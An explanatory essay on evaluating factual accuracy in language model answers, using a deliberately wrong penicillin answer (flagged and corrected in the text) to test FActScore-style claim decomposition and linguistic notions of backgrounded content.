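# Measuring where factual errors sit in language model answers

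## The question, and an example answer with three errors

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and many people now ask these programs factual questions. A reply of two or three sentences can contain eight or ten separate statements of fact. Some may be wrong, and the wrong ones can read as smoothly as the right ones. Researchers often call such errors hallucinations. They have built metrics that split a reply into single statements and check each one, and taxonomies that sort errors into types. Neither a count of errors nor a breakdown by type necessarily shows where in the sentences the errors are.

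Suppose someone asks a model who discovered penicillin and receives this answer, which is made up and contains three deliberate errors:

> Alexander Fleming, who returned to his London laboratory in September 1929, discovered penicillin after mould killed bacteria in a culture dish. Fleming regretted that he had never published the finding, and Howard Florey's team at Cambridge later turned penicillin into a drug.

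The part that answers the question is right, since Fleming did discover penicillin, but the year is wrong. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, he came back from holiday on 3 September 1928 and noticed a clear zone around a blob of mould on one of his dishes of staphylococcus bacteria.

Fleming also published his findings in *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium* (1929). The journal received the paper on 10 May 1929, almost four months before the date the made-up answer gives for his return home. According to the University of Oxford's *The Discovery of Penicillin*, Florey and his colleague Ernst Chain started work on penicillin in 1939 at Oxford, not Cambridge, and the trials on patients followed at the Radcliffe Infirmary in the same city.

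None of these errors is the main point of its sentence. The wrong year is mentioned in passing, in a relative clause. The wrong university is in a two-word phrase attached to the name of a team. The error about publication is a presupposition, which is a claim that must be true for the sentence to make sense. "He regretted that he had never published" presupposes that he had never published. Linguists call the main point of a sentence its at-issue content, and they have tests to distinguish it from the rest. A backgrounded claim is one that a sentence conveys without making it the main point.

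### Splitting the answer into claims

A claim, here, is a single statement that someone can extract from an answer and check separately. (Papers also use "atomic fact" or "subclaim".) The usual way to measure the factual quality of a long answer is to split it into claims, check each claim against a chosen source, and combine the verdicts into a score. This is decompose-then-verify. Done by hand on the penicillin answer, with the American Chemical Society's history as the source, it gives something like this:

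| No. | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin. | Supported |
| 2 | Fleming's laboratory was in London. | Supported |
| 3 | Fleming returned to his laboratory in September 1929. | Contradicted (1928) |
| 4 | Fleming made the discovery after mould killed bacteria in a culture dish. | Supported |
| 5 | Fleming never published the finding. | Contradicted (June 1929) |
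| 6 | Fleming regretted that he had never published the finding. | No support; depends on claim 5 |
| 7 | Howard Florey's team turned penicillin into a drug. | Supported |
| 8 | Florey's team was at Cambridge. | Contradicted (Oxford) |

The chosen source supports four of the answer's eight claims. The answer's factual precision, meaning the fraction of its claims that the source supports, is therefore 50%.

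Claim 6 is hard to classify. The history contains nothing about regret, and Fleming did publish, so he had no failure to publish to regret. It would be harsh to call this a fourth error, because the claim is wrong only because claim 5 is. It still lowers the score, so a single false presupposition counts against the answer in two of its eight claims.

### The 2023 definition

Decompose-then-verify, as a way of scoring long answers from language models, goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues' *FACTSCORE* (2023). They took the idea of splitting text into small units from earlier work on summarisation and fact-checking. Their score for a single answer is

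$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

where $y$ is the answer, $A_y$ is the list of claims in it, $|A_y|$ is the length of that list and $C$ is the source. The term $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the source supports the claim and 0 when it does not. In words, $f(y)$ is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. A model's overall score, its FActScore, is the average of $f(y)$ over the questions that it answers. Refusals drop out.

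To try this out, Min and colleagues asked three systems for short biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. One group of annotators split the biographies into claims, working from a draft by the language model InstructGPT, and a second group checked the claims against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, so the scores are of historical interest. A more durable finding is that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported claims, which a single verdict on each sentence would have hidden.

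Besides supported and not supported, the annotators had a third label, irrelevant, for text that had nothing to do with the person and for claims that build on an unsupported claim. In a biography of Ylona Garcia, for instance, they found no support for the claim that she had appeared in a certain programme, and they marked the follow-up claim, that the programme is a TV show, as irrelevant. Claim 6 in the penicillin answer would probably get this label too. That would not raise the score, since irrelevant claims appear to stay in the denominator. The published ChatGPT figures fit this reading. Dividing the 50.0% supported by the 85.8% left after refusals gives the reported 58.3%, whereas dropping the irrelevant claims as well would give about 64.5%.

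### Equal weights

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: there is no debate about whether the source supports a claim, every claim has the same weight, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

Equal weighting is the assumption that matters most here, and a second made-up answer to the same question makes its effect plain:

> Howard Florey discovered penicillin at Cambridge in 1935 and was the first to publish on it. Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, shared the Nobel Prize with him in 1945.

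This also splits into eight claims. Florey did not discover penicillin, so the claims about where and when he discovered it are also false, and he was not the first to publish on it. The other four claims are right: Fleming was a bacteriologist, he worked at St Mary's, the hospital is in London, and he and Florey were among the winners of the 1945 prize. The score is again 4/8, or 50%. But a reader who wanted to know who discovered penicillin would get the right name only from the first answer. The scores are the same because the formula counts how many claims are correct, regardless of which ones.

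The first answer alone also shows the problem. If it added that Fleming was a bacteriologist, that he worked at St Mary's Hospital, that he won a Nobel Prize and that he won it in 1945, its score would rise from 4/8 to 8/12, or 67%, with every error still in place. If it were cut to "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin", its score would rise to 100%. Min and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their score measures only precision, and a model can do well on it by stating fewer facts.

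Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) later criticized the equal-weight assumption in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They built a test set of 6,733 queries with slightly altered answers that omit or falsify key information, and found existing metrics insensitive to such changes. Their criticism concerns how important a claim is to the question. Equal weighting also ignores a separate difference, whether a sentence conveys the claim as its main point or in the background.

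### Unsupported is weaker than false

The claims that lower an answer's score are not necessarily false. Min and colleagues labelled a claim "not supported" if Wikipedia contradicted it or contained no evidence either way. Claims 3, 5 and 8 of the penicillin answer are false, but a claim that Fleming disliked his laboratory bench would also be unsupported, and it might well be true.

Min and colleagues drew 30 unsupported claims at random from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and searched the whole web for them. They found support for three, or 10% of a very small sample, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia did not mention. Some later work, such as *Beyond Precision* (2026), sorts claims into supported, unsupported and contradicted.

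The distinction could matter especially for backgrounded claims. If passing remarks tend to concern minor details, and reference works tend to omit minor details, then counting unsupported claims would make the background of an answer look less accurate than it is. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason not to treat the two words as synonyms.

The other two assumptions, about debatable claims and conflicting sources, also fail, even on a subject as familiar as this one. The month of the discovery is an example. Blake, in *The Penicillin Myth*, points out that no record from the time confirms that Fleming found the famous dish on 3 September, and that the first entry on penicillin in his laboratory notebook is dated 30 October 1928. The year is not in doubt. The American Chemical Society supports September as the month, but a checker who insisted on documents from 1928 would have to call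 it unsupported.

Claim 4 is even less certain. Fleming described the colonies near the mould as "undergoing lysis" (bursting). But penicillin acts on bacteria that are still growing and leaves full-grown colonies looking unchanged, and Blake recounts several failed attempts to reproduce the dish by adding the mould or the drug to full-grown colonies. The table above marks claim 4 as supported, but a strict checker could object to "killed". Sources also disagree about smaller details. In Markel's *The real story behind penicillin* (2013), Fleming returns from a holiday in Scotland, while other accounts put him at his country house in Suffolk.

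Min and colleagues chose biographies on Wikipedia because they are a relatively easy case. Where two annotators labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. About 70% of the disagreements were over debatable claims.

### An accurate score with inaccurate verdicts

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated the procedure. A language model splits each biography into claims. A search program then retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a second language model receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". One variant adds a statistical check and accepts a claim only if it passes both checks.

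This variant scored ChatGPT's biographies at 58.7%, close to the human annotators' 58.3%. But it reached an F1 of only 70.5 out of 100 at identifying which claims were unsupported, even when it started from claims that humans had already split. (F1 combines the fraction of flagged claims that deserved the flag with the fraction of claims deserving a flag that got one.) The score can be close to the human one despite these mistakes because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in an average. Someone who wants to know where the errors are needs the individual verdicts, which are a good deal less reliable than the score.

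The method is still in use. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt it with openly available models and restated the same three assumptions. Their scores for ten language models correlate at over 0.99 with the original automated scores but are all lower. GPT-4 gets 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% in the two original versions. The method therefore ranks models consistently, but the scores themselves depend heavily on which programs do the splitting and checking. A statement such as "half of this model's claims are unsupported" means little unless the reader knows which programs were used.

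### Why the place of an error matters

A reader who checks only the main point of the penicillin answer will look up who discovered penicillin, find Fleming's name and stop. The wrong year, the wrong university and the false claim that Fleming never published then go unnoticed in an answer the reader believes has been checked. The claim about publication is the most damaging of the three errors. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) reports that Chain came across Fleming's 1929 article and proposed to Florey that they try to isolate the compound. A company in Delft that worked on penicillin in secret during the German occupation of the Netherlands also started from that article. Someone who believes that Fleming never published misses this link between the discovery and the drug, and would have had no particular reason to check the claim, because it appeared in a sentence about his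 regret.

Two questions remain. The first is whether the instruments register an error in a backgrounded claim at all. A human who knew where to look made the split above, but a program may not turn "regretted that he had never published" into a separate claim about publication. The second is what share of the factual errors in language model answers sits in backgrounded claims. In the first penicillin answer the share is three out of three, but that answer is artificial. No study appears to have measured the share directly for real answers, so any figure has to be calculated from data that researchers collected for other purposes.

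## What makes a claim backgrounded

All three errors in the penicillin answer seemed to be in the background, but that judgement relied on an everyday idea of what background is. A claim can seem backgrounded because its words are in a subordinate part of the sentence, because the sentence takes it for granted or mentions it in passing, because it is there to support another statement, or because the user did not ask about it. These properties often occur together, but they have separate tests, which can give very different counts of backgrounded errors.

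### Grammatical embedding

A claim is grammatically embedded if the words that express it are in a subordinate clause, an apposition or a modifier. An apposition is a noun phrase that describes the noun phrase next to it, like "a bacteriologist" in "Fleming, a bacteriologist, worked in London". A modifier is a word or phrase that adds detail to a noun or verb.

A simple test is to ask which words an editor would have to change to correct the claim. All three errors in the penicillin answer are embedded, because "1929" is in a relative clause, "Cambridge" is in a modifier of "team", and "never" is in the clause that depends on "regretted".

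A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, can detect this property in thousands of answers without knowing what the user asked. But the property covers too many claims. In "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928", the year is part of a modifier even if it is exactly what the user wanted to know.

### What a sentence takes for granted

Discourse status concerns how a sentence presents a claim, regardless of grammar. Presupposition is the best-known case, and the classic test for it is whether the sentence still conveys the claim when negated or turned into a question.

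Linguists call this kind of survival projection. In *What projects and why*, Simons, Tonhauser and colleagues (2010) say that an implication projects if it survives when the expression that triggers it is under an operator that normally cancels implications, such as "not", "if" or a question. In one of their examples, "Carla stopped smoking", the negation "Carla did not stop smoking" and the question "Did Carla stop smoking?" still convey that Carla used to smoke, but not that she stopped.

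The same test works on the penicillin answer. "Fleming did not regret that he had never published the finding" and "Did Fleming regret that he had never published the finding?" both still convey that he never published it, but neither conveys that he regretted this. Claim 5 in the earlier table, that Fleming never published, is therefore a presupposition, and claim 6, that he regretted it, is not.

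Certain words and constructions regularly bring presuppositions with them, and linguists call these triggers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several that are widely agreed on, among them:

- factive verbs, such as "know", which presuppose that what follows them is true ("regret" is another);
- aspectual verbs, such as "stop" and "continue";
- temporal clauses that begin with words like "before", "after" or "since".

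Simons and colleagues also mention definite noun phrases ("the king of France"), the word "too", and clefts ("It was X who did Y").

The entry on temporal clauses applies to an easily overlooked part of the penicillin answer. The clause "After mould killed bacteria in a culture dish" presupposes that mould killed bacteria.

Claims that are not presuppositions can also survive negation. Simons and colleagues give the example "Malena, who is Juan's friend, did not go to Caaguasu", which still conveys that Malena is Juan's friend. But speakers normally use such a relative clause to tell the listener something new, and it sounds odd if the listener already knows it. After "Bob and Carl are sledders", for example, it would be odd to mention "Bob, a sledder". Projection therefore identifies a wider class of claims, those that are not the main point, and this class includes presuppositions. The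 wrong year in the penicillin answer belongs to this wider class. "Alexander Fleming, who returned to his London laboratory in September 1929, did not discover penicillin" denies the discovery but keeps the year. "Howard Florey's team at Cambridge did not turn penicillin into a drug" likewise keeps the wrong university.

The test can also fail when the context is unusual. Simons and colleagues imagine someone who asks whether France has a king and is told, "Well, the king of France didn't attend the opening of Parliament." A definite phrase like "the king of France" usually presupposes that there is such a king. Here the reply suggests there may not be one, provided both speakers assume a king would have attended.

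### Denying the main point

The other way to find out a claim's discourse status is to try to deny it. The test is based on an idea from the linguist Christopher Potts, quoted in Koev's *Notions of At-issueness*, that at-issue content is what speakers are "most expecting to have to negotiate" with their listeners. If that is right, a flat "No" should deny the at-issue content and leave the rest unchallenged.

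Kim, Yu and Ettinger (2022), in *No, they did not*, illustrate this with the sentence "The nurse, who has interest in French cuisine, adopted a rescue dog." The reply "No, he did not" is a natural way to deny the adoption, but "No, he does not" sounds wrong as a denial of the interest in French cuisine. Someone objecting to that side remark would more naturally interrupt with a phrase such as "Hey, wait a minute".

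In *Experimental Evidence for the Truth Conditional Contribution and Shifting Information Status*, Syrett and Koev (2014) showed 42 undergraduates short written dialogues. One speaker said, for example, "My friend Sophie, a classical violinist, performed a piece by Mozart." The other speaker rejected one part of this, and participants chose whether the rejection should begin with "That's not true" or "Hey, wait a minute". When the rejection concerned the apposition or relative clause, participants chose "Hey, wait a minute" 77% of the time and "That's not true" 23% of the time. Kim and colleagues report these figures for the replies "Wait no" and "No", and note in a footnote that the original wording was different.

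This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants still chose "Hey, wait a minute" 54.4% of the time when rejecting the main clause. Syrett and Koev suggest that the phrase can be a softer way to disagree or a sign of surprise, so we can infer little from it about what the main point was. But participants did choose the flat denial less often for embedded content (23% of the time) than for main clauses (45.6%).

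Their next experiment is more useful because it fixed the reply and let the target vary. Another 38 students heard and read the sentence about Sophie, or one like it, and chose between "No, she's not" (a violinist) and "No, she didn't" (perform the piece). They aimed the "No" at the main clause in 73.9% of cases and at the embedded part in 26.1%. The results varied with the form of the embedded part and its place in the sentence:

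| Embedded part | Share of "No" replies aimed at it |
|---|---|
| Noun phrase, mid-sentence | 18.4% |
| Noun phrase, end of sentence | 25.0% |
| Relative clause, mid-sentence | 21.1% |
| Relative clause, end of sentence | 35.5% |

For relative clauses the difference between the middle and the end was statistically significant. For noun phrases it was not. Even in the clearest case, a noun phrase in mid-sentence, nearly one choice in five went against the textbook rule. (Language models also tend to respond to the main clause, according to Kim and Misra (2025), in *Hey, wait a minute*.)

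Using the denial test on written answers requires careful wording. The reply must contain "No" or "That's not true", since a bare correction can target anything. Koev points out that "Sophie isn't a classical violinist" is an acceptable response on its own. In the penicillin answer, "No, he didn't" could deny either "returned" or "discovered", so an annotator would have to specify which. Syrett and Koev altered their sentences to avoid this ambiguity.

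Koev also reports a variant that suits written text better, in which the objector begins, "Wait. This is peripheral to your point but", and then states the correction. In response to the penicillin answer, this opening is reasonable before "Florey's team was at Oxford" but absurd before "Fleming did not discover penicillin".

### A false aside still counts as an error

Syrett and Koev also tested whether people ignore a false aside when they decide whether a sentence is true. The results clearly contradicted the philosopher Kent Bach, who argued that people tend to do so. This weakens the objection that errors outside the main point hardly matter because readers judge a sentence by what it mainly asserts.

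In one experiment, 60 students judged sentences such as "Australia, which is a planet, is in the Southern hemisphere" as true or false. They called the sentence true 94% of the time when the main clause and the aside were both true. When only the aside was false, they called it true 6% of the time if the aside was in mid-sentence and 2% if it was at the end. For inflammatory falsehoods, such as the claim that Australia is part of the Axis of Evil, the rate was 16%.

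Because a forced choice between true and false might have hidden people's doubts, Syrett and Koev then gave 25 students a five-point scale with a neutral middle. Sentences with a false relative clause got the lowest rating in 86% of cases. One test sentence closely resembles the penicillin answer: "President Obama regrets not running for office in 2008." Sentences like this, with a false presupposition under "regret", got the lowest rating 72% of the time and the next lowest another 18%.

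Participants were less strict about false descriptions inside a noun phrase. Sentences like "The state of Boston hosts a marathon every year" got the lowest rating only 60% of the time, and 27% of their ratings were on the "true" side of the scale. "Howard Florey's team at Cambridge" contains a similar mistake, since the team is real but the location is wrong, so some readers might accept it.

The students in these experiments knew the relevant facts, and the experimenters had told them to judge the sentences. People in that position treat a backgrounded falsehood as a falsehood. The experiments don't show whether they would notice one in a language model's answer about a subject they know little about.

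### Rhetorical role

Rhetorical Structure Theory, which William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out in 1988, describes how the parts of a text fit together. An analyst divides the text into units, mostly clauses, and links them by relations such as background, evidence or elaboration. In most relations one unit, the nucleus, matters more to the writer's purpose, and the other, the satellite, supports it. Some relations, such as contrast and sequence, join two or more nuclei. The usual test is to delete the satellites and check that the remaining text still reads as a rough summary. The satellites alone would not form a coherent text.

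This property is attractive for measuring errors because researchers have already counted some errors by rhetorical role. But it works poorly for small details. In the original form of the theory, a phrase such as "at Cambridge" or a complement clause such as "that he had never published the finding" is only part of a larger unit. The two halves of the second sentence in the penicillin answer describe successive events, joined by "and" and "later", so each half is a nucleus within that sentence. An analysis by rhetorical role would therefore record both errors as errors in nuclei.

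The wrong year is harder to classify. It is in a relative clause, which counts as a unit but may not be a satellite. Koev discusses an example in which a speaker says that a colleague, "who has a sister in fashion design", gave him a shirt. The likely reading is that he got the shirt because of the sister. Koev calls this relation result. In the theory he uses, which is related to Mann and Thompson's, result is a coordinating relation, so neither part is subordinate to the other, even though one is grammatically embedded in the other. Fleming's return to his laboratory and his discovery could likewise be two steps of a story, so careful analysts might well disagree about whether the clause is a satellite.

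### Relevance to the question

The last property is whether a claim is central or peripheral, which depends on what the user asked. A claim is central if it is needed to answer the question and peripheral otherwise. Wanner and colleagues had this difference in mind when they criticized weighting all claims equally.

Simons and colleagues define relevance in a way that can make this more exact. They call a claim relevant to a question if finding out whether it is true would, together with what everyone already knows, rule out at least one possible answer. Suppose someone asks a nutritionist what most surprised her about a class of first graders, and she replies, "They didn't know that you can eat raw vegetables." Finding out whether the children knew this would help answer the question, but finding out whether you can eat raw vegetables would not.

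Koev describes a more generous definition, on which a claim $p$ is relevant to a question if it changes the probability of at least one possible answer $q$:

$$\Pr\nolimits_c(q) \neq \Pr\nolimits_c(q \mid p)$$

The subscript $c$ stands for the context, meaning what the speakers already take to be true. Unlike the stricter version, this one covers hints and partial evidence. If someone asks whether it is going to rain, "It's cloudy" is a relevant reply even though it rules out neither answer.

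The generous version is too broad, however, for sorting the claims in a long answer. Fleming published a paper on penicillin in 1929, which makes it somewhat more likely that he discovered it, so the claim that he never published would count as relevant to "Who discovered penicillin?". Most biographical details about Fleming would count on similar grounds. Under the stricter version, only the claim naming Fleming as the discoverer is central, which is the more natural result.

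Simons and colleagues use the term "at-issue" for content that is relevant to the question. Koev separates three notions that share the name. Content can be at issue because it addresses the question under discussion, because the speaker is proposing it for acceptance, or because the next sentence can build on it. These correspond fairly closely to relevance, to the status that the denial test detects, and to rhetorical role. Linguists have not settled on one notion, as the organisers of a journal issue on the subject wrote in LINGUIST List's *Calls*. In what follows, "at issue" refers only to content that a speaker puts forward to be accepted or denied.

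With that settled, the three penicillin errors come out as follows:

| Error | Grammar | Discourse status | Rhetorical role | Relevance to "Who discovered penicillin?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming returned in September 1929 | Embedded: relative clause | Not at issue: new information in an aside | Satellite if the return is background, nucleus if it is a step in the story | Peripheral |
| Fleming never published | Embedded: complement of "regretted" | Not at issue: presupposition | Part of a nucleus | Peripheral |
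| Florey's team was at Cambridge | Embedded: modifier of "team" | Not at issue: presupposition | Part of a nucleus | Peripheral |

Three of the four properties put every error in the background. Rhetorical role puts one there at most.

### Where the properties come apart

The other three agree partly because of the example used. Simons and colleagues describe someone who asks who is coming to dinner and gets a reply that ends, "I did talk to Sally, who is coming." The requested answer is embedded in a relative clause, and it survives negation, since "I didn't talk to Sally, who is coming" still conveys that she is coming. Simons and colleagues say the speaker is really answering an unstated question about whom she has talked to. That may be so, but if Sally is not coming, the worst error in the reply is in the background. Obituaries can also put the news, the death, in a relative clause.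 Syrett and Koev quote one that begins, "Nora Ephron, who has died aged 71, was", and goes on to list her achievements.

Dates cause the most trouble in practice. Suppose a user asks when Fleming discovered penicillin and the model replies, "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1929." The year is grammatically a modifier, but it is what the user asked for. If the user had asked who discovered penicillin, the main point of the same sentence would be Fleming's name. Simons and colleagues explain such shifts by stress, using an example from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. "Paula isn't registered in Paris" suggests that Paula is registered somewhere else if the stress is on "Paris", and that somebody else is registered in Paris if the stress is on "Paula". A written answer has no audible stress, so the reader has to infer it from the question.

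On this account, the wrong year is backgrounded when the question was "who?". The denial test gives the opposite result, because "No, that was in 1928" still sounds like a natural reply. So the two tests for discourse status can disagree about an error in a date, and answers about history contain dates all the time.

Relative clauses at the end of a sentence are also hard to classify. More than a third of the "No" replies in Syrett and Koev's second experiment were directed at them. In a third experiment, participants read, for instance, that a dance company had chosen to audition Chloe, "who decided to dress in a classical ballet style". They then read the question "Why?" and chose between an explanation of the company's choice and an explanation of Chloe's. They explained the relative clause 67.1% of the time when it ended the sentence and 29.6% of the time when it was in the middle.

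Syrett and Koev conclude that a final relative clause can compete with the main clause for the role of main point. Another reading is that people ask "Why?" about whatever they read last, since the part that came last attracted similar shares of the answers in the two versions (67.1% and 70.4%). But recency can't fully explain the results, because participants explained the main clause 81.9% of the time in control sentences with other kinds of subordinate clause. Under either reading, an error in a final relative clause is less hidden than the same error in mid-sentence.

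A cleft sentence can move one of two asserted errors into the background. "Howard Florey discovered penicillin in 1935" asserts both a wrong name and a wrong year. In "It was Howard Florey who discovered penicillin in 1935", the name is the main point, and the sentence presupposes that somebody discovered penicillin in 1935. The negated version, "It was not Howard Florey who discovered penicillin in 1935", rejects the name but still presupposes the year. A program that treated everything in a subordinate clause as background might wrongly classify the whole claim about Florey's discovery as background, because the words "discovered penicillin" are in the subordinate clause.

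An attribution, too, may look like an aside without being backgrounded. In "Ellen is a passionate cook, her fiancé claimed", the last three words look like an afterthought. Yet when Koev asked nine native speakers, a very small sample, about replies such as "No, he didn't", which deny that the fiancé made the claim, they rated them 3.75 out of 5 for acceptability on average.

Finally, a peripheral claim can have a sentence to itself. The penicillin answer could have read:

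> Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin. He returned to his London laboratory in September 1929. He never published the finding. Howard Florey's team later turned penicillin into a drug. The team was at Cambridge.

The three errors are the same as before, and a user who asked who discovered penicillin still doesn't need the claims that contain them. But each error is now all or part of the main point of its sentence, and a reader can dispute it by simply saying "No".

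### Choosing a definition

From here on, a claim is backgrounded if it is not at issue, meaning that its sentence conveys it without putting it forward to be accepted or denied. An annotator can test this in two steps. The first is to negate the sentence, or turn it into a question, and check whether it still conveys the claim. The second is to check whether a plain "No" in reply to the original sentence would naturally deny the claim. The claim is backgrounded if the changed sentence still conveys it and the "No" would not naturally deny it. In the original penicillin answer, five of the eight claims are backgrounded: the three errors, the location of Fleming's laboratory, and the mould that killed the bacteria.

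This definition best fits the worry that some readers check only the main point of a sentence. A definition based on grammar is easier to measure, but it would count the year as background even in an answer to "when?". One based on rhetorical role would miss errors in short phrases. Relevance matters a great deal to the user, but it concerns which facts an answer contains, and those can stay the same when the sentences around them are rewritten.

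The definition relies on human judgement, and Syrett and Koev's participants did not all judge alike, even though they were choosing between two ready-made replies to short, tidy sentences. The category may also lack a sharp boundary. Koev (2023), in *Gradient at-issueness versus uncertainty about binary at-issueness*, discusses a proposal by Barnes and Ebert that being at issue is a matter of degree. This would matter most for final relative clauses and for dates that the user did not ask for.

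It is sensible to count borderline cases separately. If annotators found 100 errors, of which 30 were clearly backgrounded and 20 were borderline, the backgrounded share would be between 30% and 50%. Reporting that range would be more honest than picking a number within it.

The choice of definition can change the share by much more than that. In the original penicillin answer, all three errors are embedded, not at issue and peripheral. In the version with short sentences, all three are still peripheral, but only the year is embedded, because it is part of a modifier, and none is backgrounded. The same three errors therefore give a share of 100%, 33% or 0%, depending on which property the researcher counts. A model that writes in short sentences would also have a lower backgrounded share than one that puts its facts in relative clauses, even if both got the same facts wrong.

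## How claim decomposition handles backgrounded claims

Whether a claim is backgrounded depends on the sentence that conveys it, but decompose-then-verify tools check a list of claims rather than the sentences themselves. Few tools include all five stages of the full procedure: selecting the material worth checking, extracting claims from it, decontextualising the claims (rewriting each one so it can be understood outside the answer), verifying them against a source, and removing duplicates before averaging. A backgrounded error can be lost at any stage, and at some stages it can be duplicated.

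How a decomposition tool handles the three errors in the penicillin answer (the wrong year, the wrong university and the false presupposition about publication) depends on design choices that researchers mostly made for other reasons. Most published tests of these tools used models from 2023 to 2025, such as GPT-4o, so newer models may do better with the same instructions.

### Selecting what to check

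FActScore splits every sentence into claims and checks them all. Later tools are more selective. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, *Long-form factuality in large language models*, 2024) builds on FActScore's splitting prompt, then uses a language model to revise each claim and decide whether it is relevant to the question. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps only verifiable claims. Claimify (Metropolitansky and Larson, *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, 2025) also filters out opinions, advice and speculation, but according to its prompt, relevance to the question does not matter.

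Since the penicillin errors are all peripheral, a relevance check might well discard the claim that Florey's team was at Cambridge, and the error would then not count toward the score. Relevance checks can also remove central claims. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined SAFE's output for one answer about a priori and a posteriori knowledge. They found that the check had discarded the claim that a priori knowledge is independent of experience, which is the definition of the term.

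Claimify's selection stage can help with backgrounded claims. If a sentence mixes verifiable and unverifiable content, a language model rewrites it to keep only the verifiable part. In one example from the prompt, "John, the CEO of Company X, is a notable example of effective leadership" becomes "John is the CEO of Company X". The main point is an opinion, so only the apposition remains. In another, a sentence about what the partnership between two companies illustrates becomes a statement that the partnership exists, which the original presupposed. If the penicillin answer had called Florey's team at Cambridge an inspiring example of teamwork, Claimify should have kept the location and dropped the praise.

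In the next stage, a language model looks for ambiguities that the question and the surrounding text do not resolve. If it finds one, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. One discarded item was about the announcement of a winning project "by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018". It is unclear whether Taniguchi made the announcement or the project, so the date went unchecked too. Such losses were fairly rare, affecting 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the language model.

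Metropolitansky and Larson compared several claim extraction tools on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, in which annotators had marked the sentences containing factual claims. Using GPT-4o, SAFE extracted at least one claim from 99.5% of those sentences, Claimify from 93.9% and VeriScore from 67.8%. SAFE's result is less impressive because it also extracted claims from 93.5% of the sentences that contained none. The comparison seems to cover SAFE's splitting and rewriting steps but not its relevance check, which could remove more claims.

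### Extracting claims

A tool can keep a sentence but leave an error in it off the list of claims. For example, it could extract "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin" from the first sentence of the penicillin answer and ignore the relative clause with the wrong year.

To measure this, Metropolitansky and Larson had a language model break each sentence into distinct pieces of information, called elements, and mark which were verifiable. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has three elements, two of them verifiable. They then used a second prompt to check whether the extracted claims covered each element.

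One of the tools in this test, DnD, splits sentences and rewrites the resulting claims in a single step. It comes from Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*. The results with GPT-4o were as follows:

| Tool | Number of claims | Verifiable elements covered | Claims that follow from the source text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 29,036 | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Claimify | 12,533 | 87.6% | 99.0% |
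| SAFE | 24,185 | 87.4% | 96.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 56.1% | 99.2% |

The tools missed between 8% and 44% of the verifiable information. VeriScore's poor result is partly due to the language model used with it. On a combined measure of including verifiable content and leaving out the rest, VeriScore scored 62.5 with GPT-4o but about 75 with Mistral Large and 77 with DeepSeek-V3.

These coverage figures are probably a little too high. Metropolitansky and Larson checked 806 of the coverage labels by hand and disagreed with 25. In 24 of those, the program had wrongly marked an element as covered by a tool.

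A bigger difficulty for backgrounded claims is that an element counts as covered even if an extracted claim only implies it. If a tool extracts only "Fleming regretted that he had never published the finding" from a clause, it could get credit for covering the claim that he never published it, although no checker would assess that claim separately.

The list of elements can also omit presuppositions from the start. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed a sentence about Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed. The program had listed the constant speed of light as an element, but they rejected it. They reasoned that the sentence gives Einstein's viewpoint and makes no general assertion about light. But "recognition that" behaves like "regretted that". "Einstein did not recognise that light always travels at a constant speed" still conveys that it does, so the rejected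 element is a presupposition by the projection test.

The prompt for testing whether claims follow from a sentence contains a related rule. It treats both "John found X" and "John reported X" as statements about John that do not establish X. That is sensible for "reported", since people report false things, but doubtful for "found", because if someone finds that a bridge is closed, the bridge is closed. The rule concerns what people say and do, so it may not extend to regret. If it does, a tool loses a point for accuracy when it extracts "Fleming never published the finding" from the penicillin answer, but not when it leaves that presupposition inside the claim about regret.

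The claim about regret would probably still lower the answer's score, but the verdict would be "unsupported", and readers couldn't tell from it that the answer was wrong about whether he published.

The extraction studies don't show whether extraction misses backgrounded claims more often than others. Metropolitansky and Larson separate verifiable elements from unverifiable ones in their coverage results, but they don't separate main clauses from relative clauses, appositions or presuppositions. The error categories in the other studies don't show this either.

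The closest evidence on how decomposition handles backgrounded claims comes from *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers applied SAFE to answers to 14 user prompts, and four annotators examined the 451 extracted claims. The annotators judged 12.68% of the claims incomplete, and 51% of the incomplete claims had lost a condition. For example, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more but dropped "if the demand for gold as jewelry were to disappear". The dropped words are a subordinate clause, which suggests that extraction can be unreliable with such clauses. But a condition isn't a backgrounded claim, because a writer who uses an "if" clause doesn't assert that its content is true. The annotators also looked for missing facts, but only for relations of time and cause between statements, so they would not have counted a relative clause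 that SAFE had skipped.

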